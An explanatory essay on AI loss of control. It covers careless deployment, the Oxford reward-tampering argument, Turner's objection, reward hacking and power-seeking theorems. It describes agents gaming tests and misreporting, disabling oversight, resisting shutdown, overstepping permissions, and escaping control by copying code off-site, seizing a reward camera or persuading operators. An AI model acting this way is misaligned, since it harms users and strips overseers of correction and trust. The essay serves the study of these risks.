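# Careless deployment and the risk of losing control of AI

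## What does it mean to say that catastrophe depends on deployment?

In discussions of AI risk, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Some researchers think it could end in human extinction, and others find that implausible. Many of the warnings are that disaster will follow if people build a certain kind of system and deploy it in a certain way. Someone can accept all the reasoning behind such a warning and still expect no disaster, because whether people will meet the condition is a separate question and they think people will have more sense. The risk therefore depends partly on how likely people are to meet the condition, which differs between warnings.

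### The warnings

Two early statements come from Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at the University of Oxford, and Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student working with him. Cohen was lead author of a 2022 paper about reinforcement learning agents, which learn from experience which actions bring them reward. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarised the paper's finding that, "subject to several assumptions", a sufficiently advanced agent would be a serious danger to people because it would do best by taking control of the reward itself. Cohen then asked whether policymakers could write laws to ensure that nobody ever deploys such agents, and whether researchers could design advanced agents to which those assumptions don't apply.

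On 25 January 2023 the two men gave evidence to the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Cohen told members superhuman AI carried a particular risk, "that it could kill everyone". He said the danger came from "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world", meaning systems that work out the distant effects of their actions using a picture of the world built from data. He did not expect systems that only make predictions to kill everyone, and he thought a system that imitates a person would be no more likely to take over the world than that person.

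A member asked whether regulation could realistically prevent this. Cohen replied by imagining a button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but actually kills everyone. If every government understood what the button does, he said, none would race to reach it. Osborne was also hopeful about international rules, but he said Google had publicly said it was willing to "recalibrate" the risk it took in releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI.

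The third statement comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which the journal Science published in May 2024: "Without sufficient caution, we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". The paper names human extinction as a possible result. It has many more authors, including Stuart Russell and several others from the University of California, Berkeley, and a number from Oxford. Its condition, a lack of caution, is much vaguer than Cohen's class of algorithms and covers design, testing and law as well as deployment. The paper also describes how people could lose control without any AI scheming, as companies and armies hand decisions to AI systems because human checking is expensive and rivals have stopped paying for it.

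Other writers expect caution to help less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats deploying highly capable, autonomous systems as an unacceptable risk while researchers understand so little about what goals these systems acquire in training, and adds that the research needed may take decades. On that view, deploying such a system carefully is nearly as dangerous as deploying it carelessly.

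### An agent in a shop

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose the owner of a small online shop tells an AI system to raise the shop's profits and then goes on holiday.

The system is an *agent* because it pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools and with limited human input between steps. Its goal is *open-ended* because no level of profit would give it a reason to stop, whereas "sell the last forty umbrellas by Friday" has a clear end. The agent's *planning horizon* is how far ahead it weighs the consequences of its actions. It might cut some prices if its horizon is a day, but sell at a loss until a competitor closes if its horizon is two years. A *long-term planning agent* is one that plans towards a goal over long periods at least as well as people do.

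*Capability* is what a system can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do in real use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, associate capability with ideal conditions and propensity with actual deployment. The shop's agent may be able to write fake customer reviews, but whether it does so in a slow month, with the owner away, depends on its propensity.

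*Affordances* are the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world. Here they are an email account, a login to the supplier's ordering page and a bank account. *Permissions* are what the owner allows the system to do with them, such as reading the bank balance but making no payments, or paying bills of up to £200. Each is of little use without the other, since an agent with permission to order stock can't do so without a supplier login. The *deployment context* is what people use a system for and the setting in which it works. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transcribes old documents for an army with one that selects the army's targets. Both settings are military, but a malfunction in the transcription system would do far less harm.

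*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals a system acts on and those its developers or users intended. The owner wanted a healthier business, but the agent tries to raise the number in the profit column, so it stops answering refund requests. Osborne told the committee about a dog in Paris in 1908 that earned a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine. People later found it patrolling the bank and pushing children in. The reward was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that looked fine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

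A misaligned system can still be under control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that enough safety measures might also keep an unaligned one under control. For example, an agent with a bad goal can do little damage if it has a £50 spending limit and an owner who reads its emails every evening. People's hopes for careful deployment depend entirely on this difference between alignment and control.

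*Deployment* here has a wider meaning than usual: putting a system in a position to affect the world, whoever does it and whatever they call it. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deployment as putting a system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings. But a system can affect the world before it has any customers. Developers can use their own agents inside the company, for instance to help build the next system. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development among the high-stakes contexts, partly because of concerns that AI systems that speed up this research could set off explosive growth in capabilities. A test also counts as deployment if the test environment is connected to the outside. If the shop agent gets a trial run with a live email account, it will send real emails to real suppliers. When a member of the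 committee suggested simply pulling the plug, Cohen answered that a clever enough system might first use the internet to copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. It could do this before the product launched if it had a network connection. Bengio and colleagues noted that governments' first rules for AI often left out systems still in research and development.

### How much control, and whose

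The opening definition of loss of control is close to the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers things that have already happened. Stix and colleagues give two examples: OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option, and a coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term much more narrowly, only for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

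To sort this out, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to put a cost on the outcome. They ended up with three degrees:

- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain. They draw the upper edge at about $1.4 billion of damage, which they adapted from a United States government threshold for an event of national importance.
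- *Bounded* loss of control: great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually drag the systems offline.
- *Strict* loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. The other four scenarios are of this kind.

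If the shop's agent orders 300 umbrellas without asking and the owner cancels the order, that is a deviation. Stix and colleagues would not call it loss of control, though they acknowledge that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

The scheme is meant to measure separately how severe a harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, but Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore falls on a single line from small to enormous, which leaves no place for harm that is mild but permanent. Showing that a harm is irreversible does not by itself show that it is catastrophic, or vice versa. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) observed that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for years and the internet has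 not collapsed.

Sources do not appear to agree on what "loss of control" means. A policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls it "poorly defined to date". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery. Uuk and colleagues count it as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

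Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control then comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular. The shop owner might keep perfect command of the agent and still lose control of the business, because the agents of larger shops have bought up all the stock. Or the agent might be unmanageable while the owner, who also has a market stall, gets along fine. On this account, people can lose some control through the behaviour of AI systems far below superhuman ability, and the potential for that has existed for a long time. That seems right, but it makes loss of control so broad that the phrase no longer refers specifically to what Cohen was warning about. It seems better to keep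 to control over the AI system and to state the degree of loss each time. The claim that careless deployment leads to loss of control is plainly true of deviations, but nobody has observed a case of the strict kind.

### Three ways for deployment to be decisive

People who say that everything depends on deployment may mean that there can be no catastrophe without it. Under the wide definition above, this is close to a truism, because a system that nobody has put in a position to affect the world does not affect it. Deployment is also not the only requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions that would all have to be present: sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. Even if catastrophe requires deployment, it doesn't follow that the deployment must be careless.

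A stronger claim is that deployment explains most of the difference between safe and unsafe outcomes. Whether this is true depends on what else varies. In an invented example, a hundred shops each use an AI agent, and harm occurs only if the agent has a bad goal and full access to the bank account. If ninety agents have bad goals and fifty have full access, and the two are unrelated, then 45 of the 50 shops with full access come to harm and none of the others does, so access seems to explain nearly all of the difference. If instead fifty agents have bad goals and ninety have full access, then 45 of the 50 agents with bad goals do harm and none of the others does, so the agent's goals seem to explain nearly all of it. The mechanism is the same in both cases. Whether deployment or the system itself better explains the outcomes depends on how common misalignment and broad access are, and nobody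 has good figures for either in advanced agents. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that matter for loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated none of them highly on whether its findings would carry over to real deployment.

The claim could also mean that deployment is the factor people can most easily change. This is roughly why Stix and colleagues concentrate on it. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities would produce loss of control, or at what level, whereas anyone can ask whether an agent needs a bank account. The shop owner cannot retrain the model but can lower its spending limit this afternoon. That makes deployment a good place to intervene, even if most of the danger comes from the system. Lowering a limit is technically easy, but the owner may refuse because the agent earns more without one. Restraint also depends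 on knowing the danger, as with Cohen's button on Mars, which stays unpressed only if everyone knows what it does.

### What counts as careless

*Careless deployment* means giving a system goals, access, resources or time without first showing, by a standard set beforehand, that the risk is acceptable.

That definition leaves out the outcome, as it must. An owner who hands the agent the shop's bank account on a whim is careless even if nothing goes wrong that year. Another owner might write down the largest loss the shop could bear, test the agent on a copy of the shop, cap its spending accordingly and still lose money. That owner was unlucky, or had a poor standard, but was not careless. If every deployment that ends badly is called careless, then "only careless deployment leads to catastrophe" becomes true by definition, and nobody could use it to decide what to do beforehand.

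Bengio and colleagues describe what such a showing might look like for the most powerful systems. They borrow the *safety case* from industries such as aviation and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument that a system will stay within acceptable limits, based on claims that evidence could prove false. The developer carries the burden of proof, and the government sets the limits. A developer that set its own limit could choose a lax one and pass. The definition of carelessness would not apply, because it covers only failure to meet a standard.

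For some systems, it may be impossible to show that deployment is safe. Cohen told the committee that "a bunch of tests" would not help much in finding out whether a system would do something truly catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues say that present evaluations can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. If that also holds for long-term planning agents, and no other kind of evidence can show that they are safe, then every deployment of such an agent is careless, whatever precautions people take.

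## Which deployment conditions does the Oxford argument need?

When Cohen told the committee that long-term planning agents could kill everyone, he was drawing on an argument he had published with Osborne and Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of ideal AI agents. Their paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), explains why an agent that has to infer its goal from what it observes may have reason to take control of its own reward. The argument needs six assumptions to get from there to human extinction. Some concern how an advanced agent reasons. Others hold only if people deploy the agent in a certain way, so a more careful deployer could make them false.

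### The box and the camera

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as a number, along with other observations. It uses past rewards to predict how much reward its actions will bring, and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The paper's example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, Cohen explained that any real measure of how good the world is would have flaws. The example assumes away this familiar difficulty by making the box's measure perfect, and he argues that things go wrong even then.

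An interviewer asked why people couldn't just tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen replied that he had seen no convincing way to turn such a sentence into a program that picks actions as intended, though he didn't claim it was impossible. Until somebody finds a way, people have to convey the goal through a physical process, such as the camera and its wires.

After running for a while, the agent can explain its rewards in two ways. On what Cohen calls the *distal* model, reward equals the number on the box. On the *proximal* model, reward equals the number the camera reads. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit every past reward perfectly. In terms of probability, the data leave the odds between the models exactly where they started:

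P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

More readings would not separate the models, however many the agent took. The agent has to make the two numbers differ, for example by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. It then receives a reward of 1, which refutes the distal model. The test always has this result because the agent's reward comes from the camera. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that if an agent concludes it was the sending of the reward that pleased people, no observation can prove it wrong.

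The test is worth running if the agent expects to gain more reward from it than it loses by running it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent gets a reward of 0.6 an hour by honestly improving the world, gives the proximal model a 10% chance of being right, and would lose one hour's reward by running the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can keep the paper in place and get 1 an hour, which is 0.4 more than before. The expected gain is 10% of 0.4, or 0.04, for every remaining hour, so the test is worth running if more than 15 hours remain afterwards. An agent that counts rewards over the next five years would expect to gain about 1,750 and lose 0.6.

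### Why the agent would need so much energy

If the agent put a piece of paper in front of the camera, people would soon notice and switch the agent off. An agent with a long horizon would do better to make sure first that nobody could interfere. Cohen and Hutter argued in The Conversation that it could then always do a little more to ensure that the camera keeps seeing a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling people would all remain threats, and using more energy could always reduce the risk from them. The agent would not count energy use against an action, because it values only reward. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the agent would take any action that raised the chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%.

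The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, some of which they need to grow food. In the Oxford argument, the agent wins and leaves people none. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile to people.

The interviewers suggested that the agent might find it easier to alter its own memory so that it always recorded a perfect reward. Cohen answered that people would shut down an agent that did only that, so over a long horizon it would still do better by stopping them.

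### The six assumptions

Cohen restated and defended all six in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote soon after the paper. In plainer words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as people do.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning something, and acts rationally on that understanding.
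3. An advanced agent probably doesn't start with a strong bias towards the goal people intended and against the goal of controlling the physical signal.
4. Finding out which of those goals is right costs little, whichever of them it turns out to be.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less than perfect player at a game, if winning is possible.

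The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the signal and then pursue it, and the other two let it win the resulting contest with people. "Sufficiently advanced" sets a high bar. In the essay, Cohen defines the dangerous level as being able to take over the world, and he doesn't expect human-level AI to pose an existential risk except by helping to build something more capable. This makes the assumption about winning almost true by definition, as he more or less acknowledges, so doubting it amounts to doubting that such an agent will ever exist.

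Forming hypotheses, learning rationally and winning contests depend on the agent's competence, which a deployer can change only by choosing a weaker agent or one that works differently. The remaining assumptions depend heavily on the setting. A strong bias towards the intended goal is likely only in some environments. Whether a takeover is possible depends on which actions are available to the agent. Whether the agent can run a test without losing much reward depends on how far ahead it plans and whether it still receives reward.

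### What a deployer can take away

The argument needs an environment that is unknown to the agent. In chess, programmers can give the agent the rules, so it has nothing to learn about where reward comes from. Cohen thinks even a chess agent that had to learn this would probably be safe. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one that includes planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. An agent that had only ever seen chessboards would have no reason to use moves to test the more complicated theory, so the argument would fail at that step.

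Nobody can write the rules of the real world into a program, and most paid work takes place in the real world. Some useful problems fit inside a small artificial world. Cohen's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. But people had to pick out those problems, and he expects a very advanced agent to be better than people at picking them. Operators would then have little reason to keep it in an artificial world. He also expected developers to build agents on top of models that had already learned about the world. Agents built on language models fit that description. They have read about cameras and computers in training, so including a camera in a theory adds little complexity for them.

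One of the podcast's hosts proposed covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that somebody would have to convey this to the agent too, perhaps by pressing a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera reads unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits the data. Enough such measures might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, a possibility Cohen said he would like people to investigate.

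**The rich set of actions.** An agent can't take over the world if none of its available actions would lead to that. Cohen thinks cutting off its internet access is not enough if it can still talk to somebody outside. His essay cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI that asked its operator for wider access. Two of the three operators agreed, although all three had believed nothing could persuade them.

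Cohen's own design shuts the operator in a room with the agent. The agent can only display text, the operator rewards good answers, and sensors end the session if information might be leaking out. The agent counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it might flatter or mislead the operator, but it has nothing to gain from what the operator does afterwards. This time limit is essential. If the agent counted later rewards, it could gain by persuading the operator to carry out a plan after leaving, and confinement wouldn't prevent this. The design also limits the agent's usefulness, since people can get from it only what the operator understands. Cohen admits that the design would be "a bit of an ordeal" to set up and doesn't expect it to be common unless regulation requires it.

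He has much less confidence in ordinary permissions. He argues that having a person approve each action would offer almost no protection against a very advanced agent, because any workable plan for gaining power must already consist of actions that don't look suspicious. He rejects an off switch for much the same reason he gave the committee about pulling the plug. Both measures may work well on weaker agents, which the paper is not about.

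**Long-term planning.** Researchers call an agent with a short planning horizon *myopic*. With the invented figures above, an agent that counted only the next five hours wouldn't run the test, because it would expect to lose 0.6 and gain less than 0.2. The loss is small only compared with what an agent could gain over a long future. A myopic agent would also have little reason to take over the world, because it ignores any benefits beyond its short horizon.

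It isn't obvious how short the horizon has to be. If a timer marks the end of the hour, the agent may be able to interfere with it and go on collecting reward. Cohen therefore suggested asking how long the agent would need to break the timer, which might be much less time than it would need to conquer the world. The agent can still learn from all earlier sessions, but it would be bad at work whose results arrive late. The shop owner from the earlier example wants the business to be in good shape in two years, and so has a reason to prefer an agent that plans that far ahead.

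**Cheap experiments.** After the paper came out, Cohen noticed that the argument also needs the test to be possible. He treats this as part of the assumption about cost, by counting an impossible test as infinitely expensive, but acknowledges that he could have separated the two. If people stop showing the agent its reward once training is over, and the agent knows this, it will never again observe anything on which the two models' predictions differ. It then has to act on both, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. In the example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and devote vast resources both to protecting it and to raising the number on the box. People could benefit from this compromise, since the number on the box measures how good the world is.

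Without continual learning, the agent could no longer refine its idea of what people want, and Cohen doubts that many developers would give it up without a good reason. In the interview, he noted that ChatGPT's users could not enter rewards and that the developers supplied them in training. The argument could still apply to chatbots, because Cohen counts as a reward any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. If an assistant has learned that its goal is to hear "perfect, that's great", it could try to control what its microphone picks up.

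### Deploying a different kind of agent

Cohen and colleagues also discuss ways out that leave the setting alone and change how the agent chooses its actions.

With *imitation learning*, the system predicts what a person would do and does that, so a takeover would be an obvious mistake in its predictions. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he would ideally like everyone to use imitation and ignore his other suggestions, but he accepts that some people will want better-than-human performance.

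*Quantilization* is a compromise between imitating and maximising. The system imitates a person but chooses only from the best of what that person might do, for instance the top 10% by expected reward. In principle it never does anything a person would never do. But a careful imitation is uncertain about unfamiliar situations and gives small probabilities to actions it merely can't rule out. Suppose the most rewarding course of action is a disastrous one to which the imitation gives a one-in-a-million chance. A system choosing from the best 10% would pick it about once in 100,000 times. A system choosing from the best trillionth could pick it every time, just as a reward maximiser would, because one in a million is far larger than a trillionth. Cohen thinks researchers could avoid this with an imitator that asks for another demonstration when it is unsure.

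The *risk-averse* agent keeps many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst forecast among them. For a drastic new plan, at least one model will forecast disaster, so the agent rejects it. If every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This violates the assumption about rational learning, because the agent declines experiments that look worthwhile on average. Cohen had worked out the design only in theory. He thought a similar practical system, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, might plausibly be safe if scaled up to superhuman level.

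*Inverse reinforcement learning* helps less. The agent watches people act, infers what they are trying to achieve and pursues that goal. But a machine has to record their actions, and the agent could also infer from the data that people are trying to make human-like actions appear in the recording. It could achieve that goal by taking over the machine.

Companies already use something close to quantilization. When they train chatbots, they typically start from a model that imitates human text, reward it for good answers and penalise it for straying too far from the original. In his essay, Cohen noted that OpenAI had tuned the strength of the penalty to get the best performance, and he expected the company to loosen it as reinforcement learning improved. A developer that sets a safety measure to maximise performance will probably drop it when it starts to reduce performance.

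Another problem with all these ways out is that one careful developer is not enough. Cohen puts the chance of catastrophe above 35%, partly because he doubts that, without laws, everyone able to build such an agent would avoid the conditions his argument assumes. In 2024 he and others proposed a ban on building the most dangerous long-term planners.

### Would a trained system pursue reward at all?

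The main objection to the argument comes from Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he accepts that reward shapes a system during training but denies that the system will therefore come to seek it. If a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the training strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens computations about the button only if the robot was already running them. If the room has blue walls, nobody expects the robot to end up pursuing blue walls, even though they were there every time it earned reward.

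Turner also argues that the robot would not seize the button once it understood what the button does. Pressing it would train the robot to press it again, and a robot that aims at tidy rooms would foresee that this would lead to less tidying. He rejects the idea that selecting systems for high reward must produce systems that seek reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not organise their lives around that.

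The dispute is about *reward optimizers*, agents that reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The Oxford argument needs an agent like this, because the agent has to prefer a 1 on a piece of paper to a better world.

Cohen's reply, in the essay and the interview, starts with an agent that faces a series of unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds to work out what raises the score and the rest to raise it. An agent that does this is deliberately pursuing reward. Cohen argues that a capable agent, having found that this method works, would at least consider using it elsewhere and discover that it works there too. He would describe a robot that only cares about rubbish as having a very strong bias towards the distal model. He agrees that narrow training can produce such a bias, but thinks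 it would hold back a general agent.

He also answers the comparisons with living things. People don't live for the brain's reward signals, he says, because many of their desires are innate rather than learned from reward. Evolution is slow and can test a change only on real lives. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks and adjust for them in advance.

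Cohen's reply doesn't settle the matter, though he presents it as closed. The video games show that a broadly capable agent must be *able* to work out what produces a score and pursue it, but not that it would abandon a task it had learned to pursue for the score alone. It would do that only if training rewarded it for tampering, or if it generalised from games to tampering without having tried it. Turner argues that sensible agents won't try everything, just as people can avoid addiction by never trying a drug.

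Some of the disagreement is about which systems people will build. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's behaviour directly according to the rewards it received. The agent in the Oxford paper instead learns a model of the world and searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent of this kind, would kill everyone to secure its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it. If he is right, the paper's argument is sound but applies to a kind of agent that people may never deploy.

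Other researchers think the essay is wrong even within its narrower scope. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion from October 2024, one participant objects that a network trained by these methods can learn how to learn. Cohen's video game player would be such a network. Turner's original essay left open what happens when developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model already trained on a lot of text. In 2025 he conceded that such a model might have thoughts about reward from the start, and that reinforcement learning could then strengthen them, but he still considered this a question for experiments.

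### What tampering by language models shows

By 2025, advanced language models were often exploiting flaws in how people scored their work. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that covers two kinds of behaviour. In *specification gaming*, a system follows the scoring rule literally but misses its purpose. In *reward tampering*, it interferes with the process that produces the score, as the agent does when it covers the camera. In December 2025 Turner argued that the reward hacking seen in practice was essentially specification gaming, which his essay had never ruled out.

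The closest match to Cohen's prediction may be the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how a test's scorer worked, according to the evaluation organisation METR. An agent that investigates where its score comes from is doing what the assumptions about hypotheses and learning describe. Its motive is harder to identify, because a system might look into a scorer to pursue reward, to do well at the task as it understands it, or out of a habit picked up in training. Even a written chain of reasoning that mentions reward doesn't settle this, since "reward" may just be the model's word for doing well. A better test would force a choice between the completed task and the score, as Turner's definition does, though a single choice would still be compatible with several motives.

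We also learn little from this evidence about the later steps of the Oxford argument. When an interviewer asked whether a moderately advanced agent might cause a smaller catastrophe in the same way, Cohen doubted it. He reasoned that people would switch off an agent that did anything that looked bad, so an agent maximising long-term reward would avoid getting caught. His theory therefore doesn't predict that a patient agent would tamper clumsily and be quickly discovered. Such tampering fits better with systems that have learned to raise their score on the current task and lose nothing in training if somebody finds out a week later. A myopic agent can still carry out tampering that takes five minutes, even if its myopia prevents it from taking over the world.

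## How do goals, access, resources and time change the danger?

The Oxford argument concerns an agent that pursues its reward signal, which people may never deploy. According to a more general argument, agents with many different goals would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If that is right, the danger depends heavily on what people allow an agent to do, and for how long.

### An open-ended goal

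*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some things are useful for so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, goes through the usual examples. An agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips after somebody has shut it down, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay running. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, since an agent that makes paperclips would expect fewer of them if people gave it a different goal. Money, information and better reasoning help with most goals too. Tarsney treats all of these as forms of power.

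An open-ended goal gives an AI agent stronger reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If a shop's agent only has to sell forty umbrellas by Friday, an investment that pays off next year won't help it, and a shutdown on Saturday won't stop it from reaching its goal. If its goal is instead to raise the shop's profits, it can always use more money, and a shutdown would stop it from raising them further.

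Setting an end point doesn't fully remove the problem. An agent that tries to make the sale of forty umbrellas as certain as possible could keep adding safeguards when it is already 99% sure, much as Cohen's agent would keep protecting its camera. The goal is limited in practice only if the agent also treats some level of certainty as good enough.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that the wording of a goal matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But "at all costs" comes close to an instruction to ignore everything else, and a shop owner who asks for higher profits hasn't given that instruction.

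### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to turn instrumental convergence into mathematics. Alex Turner, who doubts that trained systems will pursue reward, published one of the best-known results with colleagues in 2021. They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could expect to collect from there onwards, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

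V* is the total reward from the best course of action starting in state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The theorems compare choices by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how often each choice is best. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of two positions, and the rewards for the three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four. If staying on led to 99 positions instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in a hundred. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. They also conjectured that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources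 at the expense of everyone else.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such results don't support the case for catastrophe. He separates claims that Bostrom's definition runs together, and adds a stronger one:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
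- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The case for catastrophe depends on the last of these claims, which doesn't follow from the others. Very few people who want more money want to rule the world, for example. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law.

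Thorstad has three objections to the theorems. First, they are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and an agent might avoid shutdown without trying to disempower anyone. Second, "power" in the formula only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which might include saving the whales. Third, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to deal with.

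Another objection is that the result depends on how someone maps the possible states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example above, if Dreamland had 1,000 states and staying on led to 99, the highest reward would fall inside Dreamland in about 91% of shuffles. If agents really would choose Dreamland, people have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because its states are all much the same to them, counting states isn't a good guide to whether they would avoid shutdown either.

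Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a shuffled version of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. There are many other ways to harm her, so most shuffles of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out a criminal. Training may also make some values far more likely than others. Thorstad (2024) had similarly argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, and the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices.

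These objections seem right about the theorems, but they don't show what goals trained systems will have. Thorstad accepts that agents will probably be misaligned to some degree. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. He doubts that the misalignment would be severe enough for an agent to accept humanity's disempowerment, but his direct evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could give the right answer in a conversation, but it might act differently in a long task with tools and a target to meet.

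Tarsney defends part of the idea. He models an agent with randomly drawn values that makes a series of choices to try to get the outcome it values most. He concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do. For example, the shop's agent might have to choose between a better supplier and a longer mailing list. Each offers something the other doesn't, so we can't say which gives the agent more power without knowing its goal.

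The prediction that an agent will seek power is more useful when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it values most, whatever that is. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore gets stronger as an agent's opportunities to take over increase, and a deployer has some influence over those opportunities.

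### Access and permissions

Stix and colleagues built their November 2025 framework around the deployment context, affordances and permissions, which a deployer can control. They set capabilities and propensities aside because researchers disagree about which ones matter. The European Union's code of practice and the international safety report list different capabilities as relevant to loss of control, and experts disagree about whether a system would need to be able to copy itself for control to be lost. AI companies also measure different things when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For automated AI research, Anthropic asked whether a system could do the work of an entry-level researcher, while Google DeepMind asked how much AI had already sped up development. Nobody knows how to assess the combined effect of several capabilities that are each below a threshold.

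In this framework, the deployer first looks at the context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if one failure would quickly cause others because the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, however large the benefits.

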